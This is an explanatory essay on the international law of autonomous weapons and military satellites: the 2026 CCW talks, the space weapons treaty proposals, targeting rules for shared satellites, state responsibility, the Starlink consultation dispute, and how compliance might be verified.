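Austria wants a binding treaty because technology is advancing quickly and it fears that separate national interpretations will weaken the law. It told the September meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also wants binding rules because autonomous weapons can be unpredictable.

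Russia replied that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and it wants each state to choose its own methods of control. The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. Turkey, which has not joined the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has the narrower concern that "must" in the text could suggest those rules bind it anyway.

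China and Britain took less definite positions at the September meeting. China supported developing rules by consensus and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain wanted to preserve the agreement the experts had reached and to keep the work in the CCW, with advice from lawyers, engineers and the armed forces.

The number of states counted as supporting a treaty depends on the question asked. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee in favour of negotiating an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). About 100 favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members.

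The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations, but members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

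The decision creates no new limits in the meantime. If the experts keep to their timetable, they will finish around the year the Pentagon wants Golden Dome to start operating. They could still influence how the United States uses its orbital interceptors, but contractors will have made many of the design choices by then.

### The opposite argument about space

In the space talks, Russia argues that existing law is not enough. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional ones. A treaty that Russia and China proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014 would prohibit placing any weapon in space or using force against objects there.

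Many NATO members prefer voluntary measures. Ricci Bitti reports that they consider existing law sufficient and do not want obligations that could limit their defence. The United States has also objected that the Russian and Chinese draft has no verification system and would leave states free to develop ground-launched missiles that hit satellites. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2021.

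The voluntary approach has also had failures. The European Union proposed a code of conduct in 2008 but worked on it outside the UN, and the United States withdrew its support in 2015. China and Russia also have reason to doubt voluntary rules, since these would not prevent the United States from putting interceptors in orbit.

Russia's two positions suit its interests. The ban it supports, on weapons in orbit, would stop the American interceptors, while the ban it opposes, on autonomous weapons, could restrict systems it wants to build. That doesn't refute either argument, because existing law already prohibits attacks on civilians but allows conventional weapons in orbit.

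Governments could agree on rules for how satellites behave without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. A minimum distance from other spacecraft, for example, would apply whether a person or a program was steering. But such a rule would not ensure that a person decides whether to attack from outside that distance.

### A satellite that serves an army and a hospital

The law of armed conflict already limits attacks on satellites through three main rules:

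- **Distinction:** an attacker may aim only at military objectives, which include civilian equipment while it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage.
- **Proportionality:** the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** the attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

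Suppose a commercial communications satellite has 50 beams, each covering a different area. An enemy army uses two of them, and hospitals, banks and an air traffic service use the rest. A commander authorises another satellite to act against the army's communications during the next three days, when it may be out of contact.

The commercial satellite can be a military objective while the army is using it. If the army moves to another network on the second day, the satellite probably stops being one. Software that follows the original list would then attack a civilian object, even though the list was correct when the commander signed it. The permission should therefore end when the information it relies on is likely to be out of date, which may be well before the three days are over.

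If the software can jam the two beams separately, the commander would have trouble justifying a strike that destroys all 50 beams. A strike would also scatter debris. The commander can compare these effects beforehand, but the outcome of that comparison may change. A flood on the second day could make the civilian beams essential to a rescue operation, and the attacking satellite would have no way to detect this.

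The duty to cancel is the hardest to meet without a communications link. A person on the ground might learn about the flood but be unable to stop the attack. Where that is likely, the safest course is to require a new command before any attack on a shared satellite, so that the attack can't go ahead if contact is lost.

These three rules apply mainly to "attacks", which the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence. Lawyers disagree about whether temporary jamming counts as an attack. If it doesn't, a commander might legally interrupt a hospital's satellite link even when damaging the satellite would be illegal.

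The ICRC (2026) has proposed a stricter rule that would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature". A military reconnaissance satellite would qualify, but a commercial satellite used by an army would not, because only that use makes it an objective. The rule would be fairly easy to program and would remove the hardest judgements from the software. An armed force that depends on attacking shared satellites would probably reject it, although a person could still authorise those attacks individually.

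### Who answers when software causes the damage

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. This is stricter than the usual test outside space law, where a state is generally responsible for a private group's use of force only if it had "effective control" of the operation, as Massingham and Stephens explain in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*.

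They worry about the consequences when a company's software fails. If an autonomous repair satellite malfunctioned and rammed a foreign military satellite, the company's government would not have used force under the effective control test, because it did not direct the collision. But a literal reading of Article VI could make the collision that government's act and draw the government into an armed conflict it neither wanted nor knew about.

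Massingham and Stephens suggest that an autonomous satellite's mistaken act might not count as an armed conflict, because some legal authority excludes mistakes. But if a government never required a way to shut the satellite down, it is unclear what the mistake was. The argument is reasonable for a malfunction, but much weaker if the software did what its designers told it to do. Massingham and Stephens found no state practice on how governments would attribute an autonomous act in space.

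Military satellites raise a different problem, because a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, but software is not a member. A sensible answer is to treat the decision to activate the software as the state's act, since officers made it. The state would then be responsible even if no individual officer had committed a crime. Massingham and Stephens also suggest some form of collective or "team" responsibility alongside the state's, which is close to the unit accountability that Hepworth and colleagues favour.

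Responsibility for breaking a rule is separate from liability to pay for damage. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law that is not the institute's formal position, examines both under Articles VI and VII of the Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 Liability Convention. Under the convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. For damage to another satellite in orbit, the state pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault.

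Claims over autonomous satellites are difficult because the victim would have to show that somebody designed, tested or supervised the software badly, and the owner would hold most of the evidence. The working group also considers liability models from aviation and shipping. Some of these compensate victims without proof of fault, which would help after an accident but would not settle whether a collision was an attack.

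Governments could prevent some of these disputes before launch. Massingham and Stephens think it prudent to examine autonomous spacecraft closely, even if the spacecraft do not formally need a weapons review. They also recommend tougher domestic laws and talks between armed forces to agree on safe zones for autonomous systems. Safe zones could reduce the risk of a collision, and domestic laws could require the shutdown controls and records that a government would need after one.

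### The duty to consult: Starlink and the Chinese space station

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to hold appropriate international consultations before it or its nationals carry out an activity that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with others' peaceful activities in space. A state that expects another state's activity to interfere with its own may also request consultations.

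In December 2021, China told the UN that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites, on 1 July and 21 October, with astronauts on board. The first satellite had descended from about 555 km to 382 km in May and June. China complained that the second was manoeuvring continuously, and said it did not know what manoeuvres were planned.

The United States replied in January 2022 that neither encounter had reached its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact. China then said it had sent several emails and received no answer.

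Applying Article IX means answering three questions:

1. **Was this a planned activity by American nationals?** Yes. SpaceX is an American company, and lowering a satellite by more than 170 km takes weeks of planned manoeuvres.
2. **Was there reason to expect harmful interference?** The two governments disagreed. China considered the risk high enough to move a crewed station, while the United States considered it too low for a warning.
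3. **Did the states consult beforehand?** Apparently not. China could also have requested formal consultations after the July encounter, but it took its complaint to the UN five months later.

The treaty does not set a probability at which interference becomes "potentially harmful". China based its complaint mainly on a different article, about dangers to astronauts, so the incident did not produce a ruling or an agreed reading of Article IX.

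China's complaint about the unknown plan has a sound technical basis. If another operator misjudges a satellite's steady acceleration along its orbit by an amount a, the error in the satellite's predicted position after several orbits is roughly

error ≈ (3/2)at²

Here t is the time since the prediction. An acceleration error of 0.01 millimetres per second squared makes the predicted position wrong by about 7 km after six hours and 28 km after twelve. A cautious operator would move a crewed station if the satellite might be anywhere in that range. Sharing the planned thrust would have reduced the uncertainty more than a diplomatic meeting would have.

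#### Whether an automatic manoeuvre leaves time

Neither encounter is known to have started with an automatic avoidance manoeuvre, but the same duty could apply to such a manoeuvre. Starlink satellites now make about 1,140 of them a day. If one in a hundred raised a concern under Article IX, governments would need to hold about eleven consultations a day.

Operators often have time to contact each other. In the late 2025 case that SpaceX describes, about four hours remained after its satellite had planned a response. That is enough time for control centres to exchange a message, but rarely enough for two foreign ministries to do so. Operators also need to know whom to call, and SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often do not share contact details. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision.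 The agency asked NASA not to manoeuvre its satellite while China moved its own.

A military satellite that has lost its link is a harder case, because its government would have to consult before allowing the software to move it.

#### Whether agreed rules would be enough

Article IX requires consultation about an "activity", and nothing in it demands a separate consultation for each engine burn. Two states could agree whose satellite moves, how far apart their satellites stay and how they share planned paths. They would then have a good argument that they had already consulted about any manoeuvre that follows those rules, though no court has decided the point.

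The agreement would not cover third countries, and it would need updating whenever one side changed its software in a way that affected the other. SpaceX, for example, has lowered the collision probability at which its satellites move. A similar change to a military constellation could make its behaviour unfamiliar to nearby operators. Publishing the new rule without discussing it would still help other operators, but it would not count as consultation.

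Armed forces could agree on a minimum distance and still keep their trigger distances secret. In a war, two enemies might stop consulting each other, but neutral countries would still have a strong claim to be consulted about foreseeable interference with their peaceful satellites.

### Could anyone check whether states complied?

The two proposals from 2025 take different approaches. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega favour "adaptive and anticipatory" legal frameworks at the multilateral, regional and national levels, so that rules can keep up with the technology. They stress that AI can behave unpredictably in orbit and that a missile attack on a low satellite may leave only minutes to respond. A rule requiring human approval for every defensive action would not allow for such a short response time, while a permanent exemption from approval might soon be too broad.

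Ricci Bitti wants states to revise the Outer Space Treaty and adopt measures including a ban on destructive tests, advance notice of manoeuvres, binding debris standards, crisis hotlines and a compensation fund. He also calls for limits on lethal autonomy but does not specify them. He argues that the lack of binding rules has encouraged autonomous anti-satellite weapons, although he describes these systems as still experimental and does not identify one in service.

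Some of these ideas would be much easier to verify than others:

| Proposal | What other states could check | What they could not easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on destructive tests (Ricci Bitti) | Missile launches and new debris, using infrared satellites and radar | A test that deliberately misses or takes place in simulation |
| Advance notice of manoeuvres (Ricci Bitti) | Whether a satellite's tracked path matches the notice | Whether a person or software ordered an unannounced burn |
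| Binding debris standards (Ricci Bitti) | Whether an old satellite leaves its orbit on time | Whether a failure to do so was an accident |
| Limits on lethal autonomy (Ricci Bitti) | Published policy, and perhaps an unusually fast response | Whether a person approved the attack |
| Adaptive frameworks (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega) | Whether states publish and update their rules | Whether the software in orbit follows them |

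The tests and debris standards are good places to start because states can check them with equipment they already have. They would make orbit safer but do little to keep people in control of weapons. Ricci Bitti's proposal to reuse old satellites could add to the suspicion, because servicing spacecraft need to approach and perhaps grip other satellites. He himself warns that the owners of servicing spacecraft could convert them to hostile uses.

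Other countries can see almost no evidence of whether a person approved a satellite's attack. If the satellite attacks within a second of a threat appearing, software probably made the decision, but if it attacks ten minutes later, either a person or software could have decided. Even if an inspector examined the satellite before launch, its owner could replace the software by radio the next day. Governments are also unlikely to show rivals a weapon's code.

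A state could make a limited promise about a satellite's defences that others could check after an incident. Before activating the defences, it would give a neutral body a cryptographic hash of the authorised rules, a short code computed from them. If the satellite later caused damage, the state could reveal the rules, and investigators could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them. Investigators would still need trustworthy records from the satellite to establish that its software had followed the rules, and the state could refuse to release the rules or the records.
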